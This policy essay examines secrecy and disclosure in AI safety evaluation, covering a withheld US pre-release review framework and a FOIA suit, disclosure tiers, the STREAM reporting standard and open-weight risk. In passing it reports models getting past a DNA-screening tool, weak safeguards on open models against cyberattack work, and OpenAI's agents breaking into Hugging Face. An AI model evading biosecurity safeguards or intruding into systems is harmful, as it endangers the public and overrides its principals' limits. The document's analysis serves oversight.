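Within ten days the government used a stronger power. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, describes this as the first use of that authority to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time OpenAI agreed, at the government's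 request, to limit its newest models to partners that officials had vetted. Companies therefore had good reason to care what the framework would contain, even though it was called voluntary.

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day officials presented the final text to invited companies. According to a later Axios report, the officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so even these companies were working largely from memory.

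Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings, said the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and company employees would have limited access. Open models were exempt, but officials told the companies that this might change, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) in the Daily Signal. The framework reportedly had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents their models cause before release.

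Semafor reported concern in the industry that uninvited companies, which hadn't been briefed, might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. If they didn't, secrecy would reduce the number of models the government tests for danger.

### The lawsuit and the redacted pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, to request the framework from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury. It also requested the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme, and the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse where AI companies help to find and fix software flaws. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days, and Protect Democracy sued on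 1 September.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) makes an argument for speed that applies to much AI oversight. It argues that new models were already going through the review, so each release applied rules that nobody could examine in time to matter. It adds that California's legislature was voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. This is a practical problem because SB 53 allows California to accept an equivalent federal scheme for incident reporting in place of its own, and state officials can't compare the two without reading the federal document.

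In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed almost nothing beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides.

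The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. It included an index that describes each withheld record without revealing it, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privileged deliberation or advice |
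| Draft executive order of 24 May, offered as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged deliberation or advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; confidential commercial information |

The messages about partners start on 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were approving who got early access to a model before they had finished the rules for doing so. Protect Democracy had asked for the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists no record of them.

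### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

In August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified. According to Mitchell, people defending the secrecy also cited national security and said the framework was still evolving. In the October letter, the government gave formal legal grounds and wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

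The national-security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because FOIA's national-security exemption covers only properly classified records. Officials may have classified the framework later. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets agencies do this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part in the decision. But the order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so a court could ask why a text that officials had shown to companies as unclassified later became dangerous.

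The other grounds look stronger for some records than for others. Privilege normally covers legal advice behind a draft order. The claim is weaker for a finished policy, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that the exemption for internal deliberation doesn't protect an agency's "working law", meaning the rules it applies. The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't law. The 2015 cybersecurity statute protects information about digital threats and defences that companies share with the government, and it isn't obvious how seven pages of procedure would qualify. The government argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which is more a commercial reason than a safety one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of this as of early November.

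The government's critics asked for less than full disclosure. In its complaint, Protect Democracy says it doesn't seek classified information, and it leaves the benchmarks and thresholds out of its request. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the President on 9 September in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Like Stan, they warned that secrecy favours the largest companies.

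Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, made the same distinction. He told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide "how the program works". Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in October.

### Secret results and secret criteria

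The dispute involves secret results and secret criteria. A result is a finding about a particular model, such as which software it can break into. A criterion is a general rule for deciding which models the government reviews, who reviews them, what counts as a failure or who gets early access. The public has already lost access to some results. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its findings. But a classified benchmark keeps results secret for a reason that biosecurity groups, at least, would recognise. The seven-page framework consists of criteria, as did Idaho's Medicaid formula.

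Secret results are much easier to accept when the criteria are public. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditors, who work in private but apply published accounting standards, so an investor knows what a clean audit means. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar comparison with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how the regulator defines a violation. If the testing rules were public, a legislator with a security clearance could read a secret result and tell the public whether officials had followed the rules. Without public rules, people would learn very little from her assurance that officials "followed the framework."

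A few criteria could be dangerous in themselves, and the distinction would be less useful if many were. Suppose the threshold covered any model that can take over a particular make of power-grid controller within four hours. That criterion would be dangerous because it contains a finding. Anyone who read it would learn that the controller is vulnerable and roughly how hard it is to attack. Officials could publish a more general version, such as "can take over an industrial control system without human help", and keep the make and the time limit classified. Developers would then be less certain whether a borderline model was covered, but the executive order already lets them ask.

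A more common worry is that a developer that knows the exact pass mark might adjust a model to score just below it without making the model safer. The US Federal Reserve long kept details of its bank stress tests secret partly to prevent this kind of gaming, while publishing the scenarios and the results. In 2025 it proposed to publish the details as well. Withholding a large part of an AI test's questions, as the AAIMES Network advises, already makes gaming much harder. The two American state laws and the EU Act set public numerical thresholds for computing power, and SB 53 requires companies to explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

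The parts of the federal framework that people have described would sort roughly as follows.

| Part of the framework | Could publishing it help an attacker? | What could be public |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No | A full statement, without the privileged advice behind it |
| Steps, deadlines and who decides | No | Everything |
| Which models count as covered | Rarely, unless the definition contains a finding | The definition in general terms |
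| Rules for choosing trusted partners | No | Everything |
| Names of trusted partners | Possibly, since thieves may target whoever has early access | At least how many there are and what kind |
| Security requirements for storing models | Only in fine detail | The standard, without the layout of any one system |
| Test tasks | Yes, and publication would spoil the test | A description and harmless examples |

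On this sorting, most of the framework could be public. The government may know of a dangerous sentence in those seven pages, but FOIA still requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. The government's position is that nothing can be separated. That would have to cover any passage that merely repeats the published executive order. Whether to release the partners' names is harder to decide. An organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model is an obvious target for theft, but without the names, outsiders can't check whether officials favoured particular companies or foreign governments.

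## Sorting information by the harm its release could do

SB 53 lets a developer redact material to protect public safety, but it gives no test for telling which material that is. The names of the government's trusted partners showed how hard it can be to place a single item, and an evaluation report contains dozens. An evaluator deciding what to publish, or an overseer checking a company's decision, can ask five questions about each one:

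1. Who could do harm with it, and how much skill and money would they need?
2. Could those people get it anyway?
3. How bad could the result be?
4. What would defenders and critics gain from having it?
5. How soon will the answers change?

The procedure works only on small items of information. SecureBio's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could get past a DNA-screening tool contains at least four: the fact that the model succeeded, how often it did, the method, and the name of the tool. The name would help someone trying to order dangerous DNA, who could do enormous damage and might struggle to learn it otherwise. The toolmaker badly needs to know that its product was the one bypassed. Critics of OpenAI gain little from the name, because it reveals nothing about OpenAI's safeguards. Most of the danger goes away once the toolmaker fixes the product, so the name should go to the toolmaker at once and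 to the public, if at all, after the fix. The success rate barely helps an attacker, and critics need it to judge the model, so it can go straight into the public report.

### Whether knowledge favours attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out most of these questions after a dispute about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that malicious people would build such models regardless, that defenders have to study an attack to stop it, and that security through secrecy fails. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published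 it to show that holding it back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software carry over to AI. In their framework, a publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and wouldn't have had it otherwise. A state weapons laboratory can apply almost anything but could also discover most things for itself, while a complete novice can do neither. The people who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, able to use the knowledge but not to find it themselves. This zone differs for each part of a publication. A scientific insight mainly helps strong researchers who came close to finding it themselves, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

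For knowledge of a weakness to help defenders, a fix has to exist and reach everyone at risk. Software does well on both counts, since a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. By his own account, no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. With nuclear weapons, publication favors attackers even more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

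The paper treats AI as more like locks than software, because some of the weaknesses it can exploit are hard to fix. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and there is no patch for people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

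They were thinking mostly of fake text and voices, and their framework gives mixed answers for evaluators' current findings. If a model finds a security flaw in a program, the program's maker can usually patch it, and publishing afterwards does little harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a weak safeguard for every user at once. But nobody can quickly protect a population against a new virus. The paper also counts only the effect on security and explicitly leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as holding laboratories to account. That is why the fourth question above includes critics as well as defenders.

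Shevlane and Dafoe would not let researchers answer the second question, as they often do, by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing or that their own paper adds little to the existing literature. If five laboratories hold a dangerous result and each publishes because the others might, the result becomes public even if all five would have preferred to withhold it. Researchers should therefore ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This argument is persuasive for results nobody has published yet, but it seems too strict for a method that has been in textbooks for years, because withholding it would protect nobody. A reasonable compromise is to consider what is already public and ignore predictions about what others will publish.

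### What researchers have argued since 2020

AI models have changed who is in the Goldilocks zone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with little bioscience training to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. A technical paper that was fairly safe in 2020, because only specialists could follow it, may be less safe now that anyone can ask a model to explain it. But models also make a lot of knowledge easier to get without the paper. On balance, they probably increase the risk of publishing a new technique that no model has learned, and reduce the added risk of publishing a well-documented one.

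The researchers who ran that study admitted that publishing it created an attention hazard, since it tells people with bad intentions that a barrier has fallen. They published anyway, arguing that withholding it would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who design safeguards. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, applies the same weighing to individual tasks. The released benchmark omits the prompt for a task called "Screening Evasion", and the paper notes that the remaining tasks cover capabilities already documented in public literature.

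The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from companies, universities and governments, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that a company or country may benefit from warning others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. People can still disagree about information that is more detailed than a warning but falls short of full instructions. For both biology papers, the people who judged that publication was worth the risk were also the people who wanted to publish.

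### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief assigns 18 kinds of information from biological evaluations in advance to three tiers: publish, share within a trusted network, or disclose privately to those responsible for guarding against the risk. For eight of the 18 kinds, the right tier may depend on what the evaluation finds.

| Tier | Line | What it covers | Depends on the result? |
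|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question | What the test is meant to find out | No |
| | Scientific domain | Biology, or a branch such as virology | No |
| | High-level methods | The type of test, with one example question, redacted if necessary | No |
| | Methods for public benchmarks | Full details | No |
| | Participant profile | The expertise of any people who took part | No |
| | Models tested | Their names | Yes |
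| | Task examples | Harmless ones | Yes |
| | Analysis methodology | How the evaluators calculated the results | Yes |
| | Key high-level findings | Accuracy, human scores, and risk levels before and after safeguards | Yes |
| | Results on public benchmarks | Full results | No |
| | Study limitations | Weak statistics, bias, doubts about how far the results generalise | No |
| 2. Trusted network | Fully specified threat models | Detailed attack scenarios; the gravest stay mostly private | Yes |
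| | In-depth methods | Research design, including sensitive or proprietary material | No |
| | Detailed analysis | What the results imply for real harm | Yes |
| | Model enhancements | Elicitation techniques, such as added tools or extra training | Yes |
| 3. Private | Specific vulnerabilities | How to exploit a particular model | Yes |
| | Training data | The data that made a model better at a biology test | No |
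| | Private datasets | Unpublished test questions | No |

The Forum would circulate information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard, whereas the AAIMES Network starts from maximum transparency. The two bodies would agree on how to handle a weapons protocol or a sample size. The difference matters mainly for items with little evidence either way, because setting the default then in effect decides whether they are shared.

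Rights groups have most reason to object to rules that make publication depend on test results. The Forum says evaluators should normally name the models they tested, but not if the results expose a weakness in one of them that could significantly increase biological risk. If a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level. This protects the public from attackers, but a company that wanted to hide bad results would do the same. The brief allows evaluators to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. An overseer could also ask evaluators to state before testing which results would make them publish less, so that nobody invents the rule after seeing an embarrassing score.

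The Forum's members could not agree on whether to publish elicitation techniques. According to a footnote, many experts want them public, but there wasn't enough consensus to put them in the first tier. The footnote suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles, such as whether the model could use tools, and restricting the rest. That would show a critic roughly how hard the evaluators tried without teaching anyone how to repeat the work.

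The brief also reports that some experts think a developer should be more open when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the results contain little that would help an attacker, and outsiders need the details to check it. Overseers could use this argument more often. A company that calls its model harmless but its test results too hazardous to publish should explain why. It can fairly withhold hazardous test questions, because they are dangerous whether or not the model can answer them.

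### The STREAM reporting standard

The Forum's tiers mainly limit what evaluators publish. STREAM, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, instead lists what a developer's report must contain. It covers chemistry and biology benchmarks and has 28 criteria. Some criteria are alternatives, and which ones apply depends on whether people or a model marked the answers and whether people also took the test. The last column below, which applies the five questions, is not part of the standard.

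| Part | What the report must give for full credit | Could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability tested, the kind of attacker and attack, and why the test is a suitable measure | Sometimes |
| | The scores that would show the capability is present or absent | Hardly |
| | An example question and answer, and how typical they are | Yes, unless redacted |
| Test construction | The number of questions, and how the testers chose any subset | Hardly |
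| | The answer format, the scoring, and changes to the designer's method | Hardly |
| | Who wrote the answer key and how anyone checked it | Hardly |
| Marking by people | The markers' number, qualifications and recruitment | Hardly |
| | The instructions, and how markers settled disagreements | Sometimes |
| | A statistic for how far markers agreed | Hardly |
| Marking by a model | Which model, and any changes to it | Hardly |
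| | The instructions, a sample prompt, and how repeated scores were combined | Sometimes |
| | Whether anyone checked its marks, and the level of agreement | Hardly |
| Elicitation | The exact model versions, and how they differ from the released one | Hardly |
| | The safeguards switched on, and how hard testers tried to get past them | Yes, in detail |
| | Prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits | Yes, in detail |
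| Performance | Average or best scores, and the reason for choosing that statistic | Hardly |
| | The uncertainty and the number of runs | Hardly |
| | Results under other conditions, such as with different tools | Sometimes |
| Human comparison | The participants' number, qualifications and recruitment | Hardly |
| | Their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's | Hardly |
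| | The time, resources and incentives they had | Hardly |
| No human comparison | Why there isn't one | Hardly |
| | Another point of comparison, and its weaknesses | Hardly |
| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk, and which evidence led to it | Hardly |
| | What results would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand | Hardly |
| | A forecast of how performance will improve | Hardly |
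| | How long staff had to consider the results before release | Hardly |
| | Notable disagreements, and how the company dealt with them | Sometimes |

Twenty of the 28 lines would rarely help an attacker, so danger is a poor reason to omit them. For the other eight, STREAM lets a developer withhold the hazardous details and still earn credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report.

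A report earns one point, half a point or none for each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues consider it sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test of a dangerous model could get full marks if it gave readers enough detail to see how bad the test was.

### How three model reports measured up

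In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually, two of the researchers assessed each test independently, then all three settled disagreements and invited comments from the companies. The three also co-wrote STREAM, so they were judging the companies by their own standard, which was published after the reports.

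Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, there were 16 that at least one report met partly or fully for some test, including eight that at least one report met fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. No single test came close to combining the best practices from all the reports. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best figure for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19.

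Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared it with published expert scores and found that it beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning.

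The most notable criteria that nobody met called for example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Fear of helping attackers could explain the missing questions and elicitation details, although companies could have published a redacted question, as OpenAI did in 2024. It is much harder to see how an attacker would use a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest a more innocent reason for omitting it, which is that companies weigh the evidence as a whole and find it difficult to commit to a rule in advance. They recommend publishing an indicative rule that the company can later revise.

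The three companies were among the most open at the time, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has since become more detailed. But *Evaluation Cards*, a project that brought together 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks, found that reporting across the field still has systematic gaps.

### Results before and after safeguards

A test score means little unless the reader knows whether the model's safeguards were on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both. The result without safeguards estimates what someone could do after a jailbreak or a theft of the weights. The result with safeguards estimates how much harm an attacker could do through the restricted model. Together they point to different decisions:

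| | Released model reliably refuses | Released model often helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Not dangerous without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, perhaps even as open weights | Perhaps safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous without safeguards** | Perhaps safe on the company's own servers, with the weights well guarded | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

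Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models of the time. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated underlying ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They measured refusals with 39 open-ended questions that a safety filter had labelled unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally capable, both scoring 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A report on ability alone would have made the two look equally risky. With just 39 questions the percentages are rough, and Bowen and colleagues present them only as an illustration.

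They consider the objection that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so a model's refusals don't matter if it can't do anything dangerous. They reply that refusal rates still show whether the safeguards will hold when a more capable model needs them. They also accept that a version without refusals would be worth stealing and so needs tight security. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored *higher* with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Training a model not to refuse may damage its abilities, so even the score without safeguards can be too low.

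SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it is useful to have results both with and without trained refusals. The released model refused the DNA-screening task, but the version without trained refusals usually succeeded at it. Reporting only the refusal would hide how much safety depends on safeguards with known gaps. When even a score seems too sensitive to publish, Bowen and colleagues propose that the company publish only whether the model crossed a set threshold and send the full results to a government institute.

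### A worked example with invented numbers

Tiers and checklists settle most items, but some remain close calls. Suppose an evaluator has written a page on how it drew out a dangerous capability, and must decide whether to publish it. A simple model of the choice is:

- expected harm = *q*(1 − *a*)*L*
- expected benefit = *e* × *f* × *L*

Here *q* is the chance that someone successfully misuses the page, *a* is the chance that this person would have got the information anyway, and *L* is the loss if the misuse succeeds. The benefit of publishing depends on *e*, the chance that outside scrutiny finds an error in the evaluation, and *f*, the chance that fixing the error averts the loss.

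As an invented example, let *L* be 1,000 lives, *q* 0.5%, *e* 10% and *f* 1%. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 1.0 life. If the technique is widely known and *a* is 0.9, the expected harm is 0.005 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 0.5 lives, and the evaluator should publish. If the technique is new and *a* is 0.2, the expected harm is 4.0 lives and the evaluator should not publish. The decision changes at *a* = 0.8, where the expected harm and benefit are both 1.0 life.

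Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the whole range of options, not just publishing and withholding. For example, the evaluator could show the page only to a few vetted testers. They might be less likely than the whole world to find an error, so let *e* fall to 4%, but leaks would be rare, so let *q* fall to 0.01%.

| Net expected lives saved | Widely known (*a* = 0.9) | New (*a* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
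| Publish | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Show to vetted testers | +0.39 | +0.32 |
| Withhold from everyone | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, complete secrecy is never the best choice. Publication wins for the known technique, and restricted sharing wins for the new one.

The size of the catastrophe, *L*, doesn't affect the break-even point. *L* multiplies both sides, so raising it from 1,000 to a million raises the stakes but leaves the break-even point at 0.8. In this model, people can't settle whether to publish by arguing about how terrible a pandemic would be.

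*L* does matter once publication has benefits other than averting the same catastrophe. Openness might help people challenge a company or make better laws, and those benefits don't grow with *L*. For the new technique, these other benefits would have to be worth more than 3 lives to justify publication. If the worst outcome were a loss of 10 lives instead of 1,000, they would only have to be worth more than 0.03 lives. This is a good reason to treat a flaw in a benefits formula very differently from a flaw in a virology safeguard, even when both are equally easy to exploit.

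### Why people dispute the estimates

The least reliable input to this calculation is probably *q*. If *q* were 0.05%, a tenth of the figure above, publication would be the better choice whatever the value of *a*. If it were 5%, the evaluator should publish only if *a* were above 0.98. Experts could easily disagree by that much, since large AI-assisted attacks are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency.

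Experiments are of limited help in estimating *q*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that studying how AI assists with weapons could break national security laws or weapons treaties, so researchers often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data is also classified. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that models advance from week to week, while a large study of how much they help people cause harm can take months. It proposes predicting the results for a new model from cheaper benchmark scores, and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. An estimate of *q* should therefore include its date and the name of the model it assumed.

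The benefits of release are studied less, and secrecy hides the evidence for them because nobody can count the errors that outsiders would have found in unpublished material. Reed and colleagues' work suggests that *e* isn't negligible, since a small team working mainly from published material found omissions that affected how readers would understand all three reports. It is much harder to know whether correcting such errors ever averts a disaster.

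People's interests also affect their estimates. A developer has reason to give a low *q* when it wants to release a model and a high one when it wants to keep test results private. A biosecurity specialist is held responsible for attacks but rarely for lost scrutiny, and so may lean toward a high *q*, while an open-source advocate may have the opposite bias. Their estimates can differ widely even if they are all honest.

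### Who should make them

No one group knows enough to supply all five numbers. Biosecurity or cybersecurity specialists can best estimate *q* and *L*, and the people who would have to build a fix know most about *f*. Independent academics and civil-society groups should help estimate *e*, because they know what they would check. The developer can supply facts, but it shouldn't have the deciding vote on whether its own bad results are too dangerous to publish.

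*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a review committee for each decision to restrict research. It would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the field. The most serious claims would go to a formal standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review experiments on people. To guard against "selective opacity", the committee would publish the existence of each restriction and the basic reason for it. This is a good minimum for scientific research, but for public oversight the committee lacks a member whose job is to argue for disclosure, and a rights group could reasonably ask for that seat.

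SecureBio treats material as hazardous if it covers a topic that BioTIER lists for refusal, or if SecureBio judges it hazardous after consulting people from academia, civil society and government. BioTIER, which Marshall (2026) and eight co-authors introduced, sorts biological content into three sets, two that models should refuse to discuss and one that they should discuss. A list drawn up before anyone has seen the results is hard to use as a reason for withholding a finding that is merely embarrassing. But it will miss new kinds of hazard, so evaluators still need to consult people.

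For close calls, members of such a panel could write down their ranges separately, read one another's reasons and then revise, as in the Delphi method that forecasters use. This would show which number they disagree about, though it wouldn't make *q* precise. Quite often the disagreement may be about *a*, which is the easiest to check. If a biosecurity specialist puts *a* at 0.6 and an academic puts it at 0.9, their estimates are on opposite sides of the break-even point in the example. The panel could then ask a competent researcher who hasn't seen the page to spend a week, under secure conditions, looking for the same information in public sources.

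## Deciding whether model weights can be released

SecureBio could publish how often GPT-5.6 Sol beat a DNA-screening tool without publishing the method, but a developer can't divide up a model's weights that way. Anyone who downloads the weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities no tester has found yet. An overseer therefore has to ask the five sorting questions about the whole model, and the answers have to hold for as long as copies exist.

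### What weights give to overseers and to misusers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that several kinds of research on a model's inner workings, security and safety need its weights. Researchers who can only query a closed model see its answers after the company has filtered them, and the company may retire the model before anyone repeats the work. With open weights, a second team can repeat an audit on exactly the same model.

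But weights don't reveal the training data, which a researcher needs to trace the source of a bias. Nor do they show how companies and agencies use the model. If Idaho had used an open model to set its Medicaid budgets, claimants would also have needed the state's instructions to the model and the records the model used.

Someone who wants to misuse the model can also retrain it, either to stop it refusing requests or to make it better at something dangerous. Often the model refuses few requests to begin with. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of recent open models. The Decoder reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block work on cyberattacks when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested it.

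Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is also an unusually capable defender, so its experience is weak evidence of how a hospital would cope.

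### Marginal risk and the baseline problem

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out how much danger an open model adds to what already exists. The right-hand column below applies these steps to a recent case. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

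| Step | Question | Firefox case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Someone with about $1,000 per attack targets people whose browsers haven't updated |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Skilled attackers already study published fixes to find the flaws behind them |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Automatic updates, once the fix ships |
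| Marginal risk | What does the open model add? | Lower cost and less need for skill, with no developer able to notice and block the user |
| Ease of defence | Could new defences keep up? | Browser makers could ship fixes sooner after publishing them |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That criminals could get results like the researchers' |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, and knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this. The Firefox result makes that judgement look dated, although it came from researchers, not criminals. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already caused harm and good defences were scarce. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped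 or only partly covered some of the steps. These gaps didn't make the studies wrong, but the studies weren't enough on their own to show that open models had increased the danger. The paper's 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which publish or promote open models.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took the same approach in a July 2024 report that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models then available or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against set indicators and be ready to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

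A marginal test can let small increases in risk add up to a dangerous level, and this weakness matters more as open models improve. Suppose experts put the danger line at 100 on some scale, the best open model scores 60, and a developer may release any model that scores at most 5 points above the best open one. Eight successive releases could each pass this test and together bring open models to the line. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI warn of this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

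An overseer could therefore combine a marginal test with a fixed ceiling. The ceiling would be much less effective once one developer ignored it, because the others could then argue that their own models added no risk. Until that happens, Shevlane and Dafoe's answer applies, and a developer shouldn't excuse a release by predicting that a rival will exceed the ceiling. But once a rival has released such a model and people have copied it, withholding a similar one protects very little.

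### How far open models trail

The marginal risk depends on how close open models are to the leading closed models. Epoch AI's general index of ability put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Epoch's latest estimate of the lag in cyber ability, from October 2026, is six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model.

AISI's July estimate of the gap in cyber was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It did less well on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their cyber estimates don't show whether the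 gap widened between July and October.

A single figure also doesn't show how a model's skills differ. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, gives the scores that the model's developer, Z.ai, published. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. It was catching up there, scoring 54.4 on one such test, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

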